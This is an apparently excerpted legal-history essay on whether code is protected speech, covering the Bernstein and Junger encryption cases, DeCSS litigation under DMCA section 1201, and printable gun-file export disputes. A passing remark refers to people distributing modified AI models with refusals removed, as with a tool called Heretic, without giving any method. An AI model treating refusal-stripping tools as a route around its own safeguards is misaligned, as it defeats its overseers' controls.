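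Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to make a political argument. The export rules controlled encryption but exempted one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that is very hard to reverse. He wanted to show that this distinction was absurd because anyone could build a cipher around a freely available hash function. His source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything as it stood. That made the code unusually easy to see as scientific writing, and it makes the case a poor guide to software that people download mainly to run.

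Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech. In December 1996 she found the State Department's rules unconstitutional, and in August 1997 she found the same of the Commerce Department's. The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld her last ruling two to one.

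### The argument for striking down the licence

Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the majority opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Her argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to each other.
2. Writing that expresses ideas does not lose First Amendment protection because a computer can also use it.
3. The export rules required a licence to publish this writing and let officials refuse one for almost any reason.
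4. A licensing scheme for expression is valid only if it has firm deadlines and prompt review by a court.
5. The export rules had neither, so they were an unlawful prior restraint.

Fletcher based the claim about cryptographers on statements Bernstein had filed from several experts, including Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT. Abelson pointed out that the definition of a square root doesn't explain how to find one. One ancient method is to guess, divide the number by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat. Code is a notation for this kind of "how to" knowledge, and Fletcher compared it to a mathematician's equations or an economist's graphs. Code also lets other cryptographers build and test a working version of a method. The government offered no contrary evidence.

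The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can run a machine without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher replied that a computer can't run source code until someone has translated it into object code. This was the weaker of her two answers, since the translation may take only a few keystrokes. She also objected that, under the government's theory, any amount of "direct functionality" would cancel all protection. She wrote that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give officials the power to license speech. Her example is more relevant now that computers take instructions in ordinary English.

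On official discretion, Fletcher relied on a 1988 Supreme Court case about permits for newspaper racks. A publisher who needs an official's goodwill may tone down criticism even if the official never refuses a permit. Export officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which she considered little better than no limit. Bernstein could therefore challenge the whole licensing scheme, known as a facial challenge, without first applying for a licence.

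The safeguards came from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship.

| Safeguard in *Freedman* | What the export rules provided |
|---|---|
| A decision within a short, fixed time | 90 days, unless officials referred the application to the President, who had no deadline; internal appeals had to finish only "within a reasonable time" |
| Prompt review by a court | None |
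| The censor must go to court and prove its case | None, though the judges did not decide whether this safeguard was necessary here |

The government had one other way to defend the scheme, because courts may allow a prior restraint if publication would directly and immediately endanger the country. The government had failed to meet that standard in the Pentagon Papers case, and it did not argue that Snuffle, or encryption code in general, met it.

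Richey and Fletcher reached opposite results on similar rules mainly because they asked different questions. Richey asked whether the government had a good enough reason to restrict a disk, while Fletcher asked whether officials could delay a publication indefinitely without review by a judge. Her reasoning therefore did not depend on how dangerous encryption was or why the government wanted to control it.

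Congress could have answered her argument by adding clear criteria, deadlines and access to a court, and officials might then have gone on refusing licences. Her argument also does not apply to a law that bans publication outright and punishes offenders afterwards, because such a law has no licensing procedure to attack. A ban raises other First Amendment problems, but a government that wanted to stop people from publishing safeguard-removal tools could choose one to avoid her argument.

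### A divided panel

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used source code to discuss ideas, but he saw it chiefly as a tool for building an encryption machine. He reasoned that most people who want such code want to keep their messages secret, and that few of them can read it. In his view, exporting it was therefore closer to conduct than to speech, and Bernstein had no right to a facial challenge. Bernstein could still have argued that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work. Nelson added that the rules exempted printed articles containing code, which suggested that officials cared about the code's function rather than the ideas it expressed.

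Nelson was surely right about ordinary users. The majority answered that nothing in the evidence supported him. That was a fair reply in that case, but it did not settle whether to judge the code by how cryptographers use it, as Fletcher did, or by how everyone who might receive it would use it, as Nelson did.

Judge Myron Bright cast the deciding vote, with reservations. He joined Fletcher because programmers communicate through source code. But he also thought Nelson had a valid point that source code controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect this function. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to review the case.

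### What the panel left open

Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software was expressive, writing that "much of it surely is not". The panel took no position on object code, because Snuffle included none and nobody had offered evidence that cryptographers used it to express ideas. It also did not decide whether strict or intermediate scrutiny would apply to a rule without the licensing defects. Fletcher distinguished between stopping scientific ideas and stopping encryption products, and criticized the first most strongly.

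The panel's reasoning concerned source code, but the remedy covered more. Patel had declared the licensing rules invalid for encryption software in general and for related devices and technology. The panel thought she might have gone too far, but it left her declaration intact because separating source code from the rest would have meant rewriting the regulations line by line, which it considered a job for the executive branch. In *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), issued that June, the Department of Justice objected that the ruling also covered these other products. Companies gained little in practice because Patel had suspended her order against enforcement during the appeal.

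### How the ruling disappeared

On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announced it would loosen the controls, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case. Their order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), also withdrew the panel's opinion, so it no longer bound any court. The rehearing never took place. The January 2000 rule changed the regulations first, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel.

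Bernstein continued his lawsuit because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer, Tony Coppolino, made further concessions. According to Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Coppolino said officials did not want to hear from researchers working together at conferences about every small change to a cipher. Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the suit in 2003 without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional. She told Bernstein that he could return to court if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

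A law blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), accuses the government of relaxing its rules "whenever they looked about to be struck down" and promising not to prosecute anyone the rules still covered. LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* quotes Junger making a similar complaint. The timing fits this account, since Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department shortly before Patel ruled against the State Department, and the government issued the 2000 rule before the rehearing. But the government also had strong commercial reasons to relax the rules, so the timing can't prove that it was mainly trying to avoid a judgment. Publishers of encryption code got most of the freedom they wanted, and the government avoided a precedent that could have limited controls on other kinds of code.

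### Junger: a ruling that survived

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He worried that the export rules might force him to turn away foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify five encryption programs and some other material, and officials decided that the rules covered four of the programs. They said he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. The distinction between printed and electronic code that had annoyed Karn therefore remained after the Commerce Department took over the rules.

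In July 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against Junger. He called encryption source code "inherently functional" and wrote that people overwhelmingly exported it to transfer a capability, not to communicate ideas. He saw no difference between such software and hardware that encrypts messages.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), all three Sixth Circuit judges disagreed with the lower court and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share ideas about their work. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

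Martin thought a judge should consider the code's function later, when deciding whether the government had justified its restriction. Under intermediate scrutiny, officials would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would materially reduce them. Richey had asked for much less evidence in Karn's case. Martin accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but he found that the evidence so far did not settle whether it did in the case before him.

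The Sixth Circuit sent the case back to Gwin without striking down the export rules or ordering him to apply intermediate scrutiny to them. The Commerce Department had amended the rules after the appeal judges heard argument, so Martin directed Gwin to consider the new version. Gwin first had to decide whether Junger could bring a facial challenge.

*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* recalls doubting that Junger should sue, because a law professor could teach his course without source code and the complaint "felt too much like a put-up job". It concedes that this was a mistake, since by 2003 Bernstein's opinion no longer stood and Junger's had become the leading precedent on encryption.

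### Did these cases settle that code is speech?

Advocates and programmers often cite the encryption cases to argue that code is speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's case page, *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, ends its summary with the Ninth Circuit's ruling that source code was protected speech and the regulations unconstitutional, but omits that the court withdrew the opinion.

The precedent that remains, the Sixth Circuit's decision, binds federal district courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and it concerns source code. Neither it nor the withdrawn Ninth Circuit opinion held that object code was speech, and no final appellate ruling struck down the encryption rules. Courts can restrict code even when it is protected speech, as the Second Circuit did in 2001 when it upheld an order against posting DeCSS. Dixon (2000), in *When Efforts to Conceal May Actually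 Reveal*, found courts in "general conflict" over which test to apply to encryption rules, and the later dismissals did not resolve that conflict.

Judges can still borrow the reasoning of the *Bernstein* opinion, even though it was withdrawn. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a dispute over printable gun files, the Third Circuit called the opinion "nonetheless illuminating". But the court rejected the idea that the First Amendment covers all code, relying partly on an objection that the legal scholar Orin Kerr made in 2000.

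### Kerr's objection

Kerr's article, *Are We Overprotecting Code?*, argues that being able to communicate an idea does not make something speech, since almost any act can communicate one. Robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, he argued, and kicking someone in the shins conveys the concept of kicking someone in the shins, but nobody thinks the First Amendment covers either act. By the same reasoning, a program is not speech merely because a programmer could learn something from reading it.

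The Third Circuit adopted both examples and used them against Martin's comparison with music. The judges wrote that playing or composing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. They added that treating all code as speech would be unworkable for computer viruses, ransomware and products whose faulty software causes damage.

Under Martin's approach, calling something speech does not make it legal, as the draft-card case showed. A judge could treat a virus as covered and still uphold a ban on spreading it, because the virus does real damage and the ban has nothing to do with the programmer's opinions. Kerr's examples therefore don't prove that covering code would leave society defenceless, but they do show a drawback, since the government would have to defend even a safety rule for car software as though it were regulating speech.

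Kerr's approach has a drawback too. If a judge decides at the outset that some code is merely functional, someone who published it to teach others may lose without the government ever having to show that its restriction is necessary. His bank robbery analogy is also imperfect for publication, because a robber does the harm himself, while a person who posts source code harms nobody until someone else runs it. Handing out lock picks would be a closer comparison, and governments can regulate lock picks without stopping anyone from explaining how locks work.

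The objection weakens *Junger* more than *Bernstein*. Fletcher relied on detailed evidence of how cryptographers used source code and limited her ruling to that use. Martin said that programmers prefer to communicate in source code, but he extended protection to source code in general. The Third Circuit now makes coverage depend on how people use the particular code. Snuffle, an incomplete program written to make a point about the law, would probably be covered, but a finished encryption program that millions of people install without ever reading its code would be a harder case.

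## What happened when DVD-decryption code was banned?

DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, appeared on the internet in October 1999. It was a finished program that anyone with a Windows computer could run, whereas Bernstein's Snuffle couldn't encrypt anything in the form he published. Film studios used a new American law against such tools to win a permanent court order against one publisher of the code, but they never got the code off the internet.

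The studios gave the keys to their Content Scramble System (CSS) only to licensed manufacturers of players, who promised to keep them secret. DeCSS used a key that one of its developers had extracted from a licensed software player. It unscrambled the film on a disc and saved a virtually identical copy to the user's hard drive as an ordinary file. The user could then compress the file with other software and send it to someone else.

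### How section 1201 works

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, partly to carry out an international copyright treaty. Section 1201 of the act bans breaking digital locks, which includes unscrambling a DVD without the studio's permission. A separate anti-trafficking rule in the same section bans making, importing, offering or providing the tools for doing so. Judge Pillard (2024), in *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, described that rule as a ban on trafficking in "digital lock picks".

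A tool falls under the anti-trafficking rule if it meets any one of three tests:

1. Its makers designed or produced it primarily to circumvent a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work.
2. It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention.
3. Someone markets it for use in circumvention.

A tool with a lawful use can still fall under the rule, because it only has to meet one of the tests. Under the third test, a seller can bring a product with many uses under the rule by promoting it as a way to break locks.

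A digital lock doesn't have to be strong to qualify for legal protection. Under the statutory text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a measure "effectively controls access" if a person ordinarily needs information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to reach the work. A stricter definition would have made the rule nearly useless, because any tool that broke a lock would prove that the lock was too weak to qualify.

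A parallel anti-trafficking rule covers tools that defeat copy controls, measures that let a person view a work but not copy it. Congress did not also ban the act of circumventing a copy control, because copyright law already dealt with illegal copying.

Copyright owners can sue under section 1201 for damages and court orders. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only against someone who acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A hobbyist who gives a tool away therefore risks a lawsuit but is unlikely to go to prison.

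### The case against a hacker magazine

Eric Corley had published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly* since 1984. In November 1999 he wrote an article for its website about how programmers had cracked CSS and how the film industry was trying to shut down sites that carried DeCSS. He posted the program's source and object code at the end. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), he testified that his readers wanted to see the evidence and that omitting the code would have been like "printing a story about a picture and not printing the picture".

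Eight studios sued in January 2000. Within days, Judge Lewis Kaplan of the federal district court in Manhattan ordered Corley to take DeCSS down. Corley obeyed, but he kept linking to other sites that had the program and urged more sites to post it, which he called "electronic civil disobedience". After a trial without a jury, Kaplan permanently barred him in August 2000 from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it.

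Kaplan thought DeCSS plainly met the first test. He dismissed as spurious the argument that CSS was too easy to break to count as an effective lock. Corley also argued that the program's developers had wanted to build a DVD player for Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player. Kaplan considered that motive irrelevant. The appeals court added that even if the motive had kept DeCSS from meeting the first test, Corley would still have been liable under the third, because he had promoted the program for copying DVDs.

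Corley also argued that anyone who buys a DVD has the studio's permission to watch the film, and so must have permission to decrypt it. The appeals court rejected this because the statute requires permission to decrypt, which the studios had never given.

### What code says and what it does

On appeal, Corley argued mainly that code was speech and that section 1201 violated the First Amendment when applied to it. Judge Jon Newman, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, accepted that code can be speech. He went further than the judges in the encryption cases by including object code, because experienced programmers can read some of it. He reasoned that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel.

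Newman also answered Orin Kerr's objection that almost any object can communicate an idea. Someone can learn how padlocks work by examining one, but code is written in a notation that people can read, and Newman thought this was enough to make it speech. He accepted that most programs might then count as speech.

That did not protect DeCSS from the ban, because Newman separated the information code conveys to a reader from what it makes a computer do. A cook has to read a recipe, decide to follow it and do the work before it produces anything, whereas someone who understands none of a program can get its result with one click. Newman therefore treated code as a mixture of speech and function and held that Congress had regulated only the function. He compared section 1201 to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would have nothing to do with any slogan stamped on the keys.

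Newman therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. He readily found that the government had a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to films, and that this interest was unrelated to suppressing ideas. Corley's better argument was that the order restricted more speech than necessary, since the government could instead punish people who used DeCSS illegally. Newman replied that intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive method. Corley had also failed to propose a way to publish the code's ideas without instantly giving a working program to the whole world.

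Corley could perhaps have asked for an order that covered only object code. But anyone with the right software could soon have turned the source code into a working program, so the narrower order would have given the studios little protection.

Newman relied heavily on Kaplan's account of how publishing a program causes harm. Courts normally hesitate to blame a publisher for what readers later choose to do. Kaplan thought a tool that bypasses digital locks was different, because enough people would want to use it that a court should assume they would. A publisher could once trace pirated books back to a printing press and shut it down, but everyone who received DeCSS could copy films perfectly and pass on perfect copies of the program.

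The argument about how fast a tool can spread is strong, but Kaplan had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had increased piracy. Advertisements for pirated DVDs had risen sharply after its release, and a website about compressing films recommended it. He and the appeals judges were willing to restrict the code based on a reasonable prediction of harm, whereas the Sixth Circuit had asked for firmer proof in Junger's case.

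In *Corley*, Newman also distinguished code by its audience. He wrote that code addressed to a computer is never protected and code addressed to a user may not be, but that programmers can communicate with each other through code. His court had earlier considered software that told currency traders when to buy and sell. The sellers had told customers to follow it without second-guessing, and the court held that using it this way involved no protected speech. The Third Circuit drew on Newman's distinction in its 2026 ruling on printable gun files.

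### When a link is trafficking

Kaplan was more cautious about links. If a website owner were liable for every link to a page that turned out to contain DeCSS, people might stop linking to unfamiliar sites. Readers would also lose access to anything lawful on the same page. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for a link:

- knew that the linked site contained the prohibited material;
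- knew that it was circumvention technology that nobody could lawfully offer; and
- created or kept the link in order to spread it.

Kaplan adapted this test from libel law, which makes it hard for public officials to win damages over honest mistakes in the press. Corley met all three conditions, since he had told readers they could get DeCSS by clicking on his links.

The appeals court upheld the order but didn't decide whether the First Amendment required a test as strict as Kaplan's. Corley compared his linking to a newspaper's printing the address of a bookshop that sells obscene books. Newman thought the comparison failed because the authorities could close the shop before many people bought anything, but readers anywhere could follow a link at once. He admitted that any ruling would either restrict some communication or allow some illegal decryption, and he thought Congress should make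 that choice.

### A secret that too many people knew

The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, relied on trade secret law instead. On 27 December 1999 it filed a lawsuit in California against the operators of every site it could identify, accusing them of revealing its secrets. Andrew Bunner, a part-time Linux user who had posted DeCSS because he thought it would help other Linux users, fought the case.

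Trade-secret law protects information only while it is secret, and DeCSS had already spread online before the industry sued. According to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Bunner* (2004), DeCSS first appeared on 6 October, and its source code was circulating by 25 October. Industry lawyers sent 66 demand letters during November, and about 25 sites came down. When the association sued, it had counted at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries that had displayed or linked to the program, and about 93 of them still did.

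The lawsuit made people spread DeCSS faster. At the courthouse the next day, protesters handed out diskettes and fliers that supposedly contained the code. They made T-shirts with parts of it on the back, and others held contests to find ways to distribute it.

The trial judge ordered Bunner and the others to stop publishing anyway. He worried that if posting a secret destroyed its legal protection, thieves would post secrets as quickly and widely as they could. In August 2003, the California Supreme Court held in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* that the order was compatible with free speech if trade-secret law justified it, and sent the case back to determine whether it did.

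In February 2004, the California Court of Appeal decided that the evidence did not justify an order barring Bunner from disclosing the code. Nobody had shown when he first posted it, and online news sites had been telling readers about free downloads since early November 1999. An order could not protect a secret that anyone interested already had. The judges shared a federal judge's worry, from an earlier internet case, that an anonymous person with no money could destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to sue. But they didn't think trade-secret law could make public information secret again.

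Their ruling concerned a temporary order on limited evidence. The *Los Angeles Times*' *Court Says Net-Spread DVD Code Isn’t Trade Secret* (2004) reported that the association had also dropped its suit the month before. The case still helps compare the two laws. Kaplan knew DeCSS was widely available when he issued his order in New York, but section 1201 does not require a tool to be secret or scarce. He hoped the order would warn others that they could be next.

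### Why Norway acquitted Johansen

Jon Johansen, a Norwegian, became famous as the author of DeCSS, although he had written only part of it. In *The Norwegian DVD case*, the appeal judges Skjæggestad, Stavang and colleagues (2003) found that a German known as "the nomad" had worked out the decryption method and that Derek Fawcus had written the code that let a program pass as an authorised player. Johansen, then 15, added the buttons and menus that let people use DeCSS without special knowledge. He tested it on *The Matrix*, saving about 2.5% of the film.

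Norwegian prosecutors charged him under a law against unlawfully gaining access to data and asked for a 90-day suspended sentence. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003. The appeal court, which included two lay judges with IT expertise, unanimously acquitted him again that December. Prosecutors confirmed in January 2004 that they would not take the case further, according to EDRi's *Norway* (2004).

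The main question was whether Johansen had accessed the films unlawfully. He had bought his DVDs and was entitled to watch them. Norwegian copyright law also allowed people to make copies for private use, which the judges thought reasonable because DVDs scratched easily. A prohibition in small print on the cover could not remove that right.

The prosecution also argued that Johansen had helped other people to copy films illegally. The judges found no evidence that anyone had used DeCSS on an illegally acquired film. They compared publishing DeCSS to selling weapons or medicine, which buyers can also misuse. They held that the possibility of unlawful use was not enough to convict him as long as DeCSS also had a lawful use (Rieber-Mohn, 2004, *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case*).

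The American and Norwegian courts reached opposite results mainly because they applied different laws. Norway had no law to protect digital content, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oslo Court OKs Personal Copying of DVDs*, so prosecutors had to bring the case under a general computer-crime law. Norway later passed an anti-circumvention law, which took effect in July 2005, but parliament let people circumvent a lock to enjoy a lawfully acquired work on suitable equipment, according to IRIS, a European legal journal. American law has no general exception of that kind.

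The courts also judged the danger differently. The Norwegian judges noted that sending an uncompressed film over an ordinary digital telephone line in 1999 would have taken about 12 days, and that a DVD burner cost roughly $2,500. Kaplan considered compressed films on university networks, which took between three minutes and six hours to transfer, and expected fast connections to spread. He was right about that, but the Norwegian judges were deciding whether a boy's actions in 1999 were a crime.

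The Norwegian case showed another drawback of the encryption export controls. CSS used 40-bit keys because American law did not allow the export of longer ones when the industry designed the system. Design flaws further reduced its real strength to about 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities. By the end of 1999 the programmer Frank Stevenson had written software that broke CSS in less than a second without using any player's key, so cancelling the leaked key would no longer have helped the studios.

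### Free copies and commercial products

Kaplan's order removed DeCSS from one well-known website but did little to stop its spread. In protest, programmers rewrote the decryption method in other forms, including a long poem in haiku and a prime number that encoded the program. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, collected many of them in an online gallery that became an exhibit at Corley's trial. The free media player VLC can still play scrambled DVDs with libdvdcss, a free library that VLC's French developers distribute.

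The same law was much more effective against companies. 321 Studios, based in Missouri, sold DVD X Copy, a program for backing up DVDs. In February 2004 a federal judge in California followed *Corley* and ordered the company to stop selling software that could decrypt CSS. The company argued that its customers only wanted to protect films they had bought, but that was no defence for the maker of the tool. 321 Studios closed later that year.

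RealNetworks, a software company, had a stronger case. It held a CSS licence, and its RealDVD program saved films to a hard drive in encrypted form so that users could not easily share them. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, who had ruled three times for Bernstein, nevertheless blocked sales in August 2009. RealNetworks settled with the studios the next year, paid them $4.5 million and abandoned the product. Section 1201 had kept a fairly restrictive program off the market while free software that made unprotected copies remained available online.

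Some sellers of cruder tools faced criminal charges. Pillard cites a conviction for selling microchips that let game consoles run pirated games and a sentence for selling counterfeit cards that unlocked satellite television.

Keeping copying tools out of shops may have helped the studios a lot. Most people used the DVD player they had bought, just as most people in the 1990s used whatever encryption came with their browser. A product like 321 Studios' DVD X Copy, with advertising and customer support, would have made copying much easier for them. The DVD Copy Control Association had told the California court that piracy through DeCSS was "fatal to the DVD video format", but DVD sales went on growing for years. The law may be part of the reason, but copying a film was also slow and tedious, and nobody can say how many more people would have done it if 321 Studios had stayed in business.

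### Two later cases

The contrast between free and commercial tools was weaker when copyright owners used section 1201 against two later programs. The first was youtube-dl, a free program that downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub remove it, arguing that it circumvented YouTube's protection for music videos. GitHub took down the project, and users quickly posted copies elsewhere.

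The Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that youtube-dl worked as any web browser did and did not break any digital lock. GitHub restored the project in November, after its developers had removed some tests that referred to commercial songs. GitHub also promised to have experts examine future section 1201 complaints and set up a $1 million legal defence fund for developers. No court ruled on the dispute. GitHub had removed the code for more than three weeks because of a letter, and was able to reverse that decision once it had examined the claim.

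Yuzu was also free, but its developers fared worse. The program let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer, using decryption keys they supplied themselves. Its developers had a company, Tropic Haze, and collected monthly payments from supporters. Nintendo sued in February 2024, alleging that people had downloaded pirated copies of a new *Zelda* game more than a million times before its release. About a week later, Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million and shut Yuzu down.

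Other programmers soon published their own versions of Yuzu's code. That May, Nintendo had GitHub remove more than 8,000 copies, though others stayed up on different sites. The removals probably made Yuzu harder to find and maintain, since an emulator needs frequent changes to run new games. DeCSS, by contrast, could work without updates because the studios could not change the encryption on discs they had already sold.

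Whether a distributor had something to lose therefore explains the pattern better than price does. 321 Studios, RealNetworks and Tropic Haze all had businesses that a court could order to pay or stop. Corley had a magazine to protect, and he took DeCSS down when Kaplan told him to. The studios could not sue the people who kept copying it, because they were anonymous. A similar law would probably work better against a company that sells modified AI models than against the thousands of people who might keep a copy of Heretic. Whether section 1201 itself covers a model's refusals is a separate question.

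### The cost to research

Critics of section 1201 worried that it would silence researchers who looked for weaknesses in digital locks. An early example was Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who testified in Corley's case. His team defeated technology meant to protect digital music after an industry group invited people to try. In 2001 he withdrew a paper about the work from a conference because the industry had warned that he might be liable under the DMCA. He presented it at another conference that summer, after the industry said it would not sue.

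Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, had a more frightening experience. The FBI arrested him in July 2001 after he gave a talk in Las Vegas about the weak protection on electronic books. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed that protection, and prosecutors charged him under the anti-trafficking rule. They later dropped the case against him in return for his testimony, and a jury acquitted the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* noted that neither incident had produced a definitive ruling on what the law covered. Researchers who read about these incidents would have had good reason to consult a lawyer before publishing.

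Defenders of section 1201 reply that Congress included permanent exemptions for activities such as encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt people whose lawful use of copyrighted works would otherwise suffer. These temporary exemptions have covered film clips for teaching, computer analysis of books for research, and repairs to devices such as cars and medical scanners.

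The exemptions granted every three years help only the person who breaks the lock. The *Copyright Law of the United States* allows them as a defence only against the ban on circumvention itself, so they don't protect a person who supplies a tool. A teacher may be allowed to extract a clip from a DVD, but nobody is allowed to sell her the software she needs to do it. Some permanent exemptions are broader. The one for encryption research lets a researcher build a tool for the work and share it with collaborators, but it doesn't extend to publishing the tool for everyone.

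### Green's challenge

Matthew Green, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer who wrote about the FREAK attack, thought the exemptions for security research were too narrow. He said fear of liability had stopped him from investigating some devices and from telling others about weaknesses he had found. In 2016 he sued the Department of Justice with the inventor Andrew "bunnie" Huang, who wanted to sell a device for saving and editing high-definition video streams.

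Green got much of what he wanted without winning the case. The Librarian granted him a broader research exemption in 2018. The courts also concluded that he could sell a planned academic book about circumventing access controls, because a book written and sold to educate readers did not meet the tests for trafficking. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Huang was unlikely to win, because his device would "eviscerate virtually every single video content delivery protection system".

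Green and Huang then dropped the claims about their own projects and asked the court to strike down the circumvention and trafficking bans altogether. They argued that the bans prevented much lawful expression, such as a documentary maker's use of film clips. They also argued that the Librarian acted as a censor by deciding who could have an exemption.

In August 2024 a unanimous panel rejected both arguments. A court will strike down a law as too broad only if its unconstitutional uses far outweigh its legitimate ones, and Pillard thought Green and Huang had not identified any unconstitutional uses. Many people who break digital locks want to steal a film or repair a machine, neither of which is speech. She also thought the burden on people who did want to speak was usually small. For example, a teacher without an exemption could still play the DVD in class and fast-forward to the right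 scene.

On censorship, Pillard considered the same 1988 newspaper-rack case that Judge Fletcher had used to strike down the encryption licence in *Bernstein*. She reasoned that an official who controls permits for newspaper racks has power over speech because every rack distributes it. Breaking a digital lock often has nothing to do with speech, so she concluded that the Librarian's exemptions were not a system for licensing speech.

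Her answer about the teacher is persuasive for someone who only wants to show a film, but less so for a security researcher, who can't study a locked program by playing it. Green had already won his exemption, so Pillard did not have to decide how much the law could restrict a researcher without one. She left room for lawsuits by people who could show that section 1201 had unconstitutionally restricted their own speech, or that the Librarian had favoured some speakers because of what they wanted to say.

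## Did federal export rules stop printable gun files?

When a printable gun file became famous in 2013, federal officials turned to the munitions rules they had once used against encryption, because Congress had passed no equivalent of section 1201 for such files.

The file was for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol designed by Cody Wilson's group, Defense Distributed, and made of plastic except for its metal firing pin. The group spent eight months on the gun and printed its parts on an $8,000 machine from eBay. Wilson fired it on a private range in Austin, Texas, in early May, according to the Victoria and Albert Museum's *The Liberator*, and put the designs online for anyone to download.

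The BBC's *Downloads for 3D-printed Liberator gun reach 100,000* reported that the gun's files were downloaded 100,000 times within days. Most of the downloads were in the United States, followed by Spain, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom. Later totals are higher but cover more files and more years. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, written for Defense Distributed, put the downloads in the millions. The group had strong reason to want a high number, and most people who download a gun file probably never print a gun.

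### A letter about exports

On 8 May 2013 Glenn Smith, a State Department enforcement official, wrote to Wilson. His letter, which TCT Magazine's *The Liberator De-Liberated* printed in full, listed ten files, including the Liberator, a silencer adapter and an anti-tank warhead. Smith asked Wilson to apply for a ruling on whether the munitions rules covered each file, and to remove them all from public access until he had an answer.

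The department's legal argument had three steps:

1. The munitions list covered ordinary firearms and the "technical data" for making them, such as blueprints and plans.
2. Disclosing technical data to a foreign person counted as an export.
3. Foreigners can open a public web page, so posting the files was an export and needed a licence.

Officials had reasoned similarly about encryption. But Judge Edith Jones later pointed out in her dissent in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016) that in nearly forty years of munitions export controls, the State Department had never sought enforcement against anyone for posting files online. A deliberate violation could bring a fine of more than $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

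Wilson took the files down. He told Forbes that removing all such data from public access "might be an impossible standard", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *3-D Printed Gun Plans Are Going to Be on the Internet*. Copies were already on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, where the Liberator became the most popular item in the 3D-printing category. TCT Magazine found about 3,000 people sharing it.

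Defense Distributed then waited nearly two years for its rulings, although the regulations let applicants ask for faster treatment after 45 days. The department decided that its rules covered some of the files but not others, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). The group posted nothing new during the wait, but other designers published files for six- and eight-shot printed handguns.

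### Why the Fifth Circuit refused to intervene

In 2015 Defense Distributed sued with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let Defense Distributed publish its files while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Texas, upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

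Judge Eugene Davis, writing for the majority, thought the possible permanent harm to national security from wrongly granting the injunction outweighed the temporary harm to Defense Distributed's speech from wrongly refusing it. If the court granted it, the group would post its unreleased files and foreign websites would copy them, and no later ruling could undo that. Davis did not decide whether the files were speech or whether posting them was really an export.

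Defense Distributed argued that the delay was pointless because the Liberator was already on the Pirate Bay. Davis answered that the group also planned to release new files. These included instructions for milling the lower receiver of an AR-15, the only part of the rifle that federal law treats as a firearm. Most of the new files were still private, whereas the DVD industry had lost its trade-secret case partly because its secret was already public.

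His answer was reasonable, but the same argument would support restraining almost any dangerous publication on the internet, because other people can nearly always copy it. The group had also already been unable to publish its files for over three years, so the harm to it was less temporary than he suggested.

Jones thought the majority had avoided the real question. She argued that exporting something ordinarily means shipping it abroad for trade, and that an American who posts a free file does not do that. She also found the department's exception for information in the "public domain" incoherent. The exception covered libraries, bookshops and conferences, which foreigners can also visit, yet the department said it applied only to information that was already public. On that reading, someone with a new design might need permission to publish it at all.

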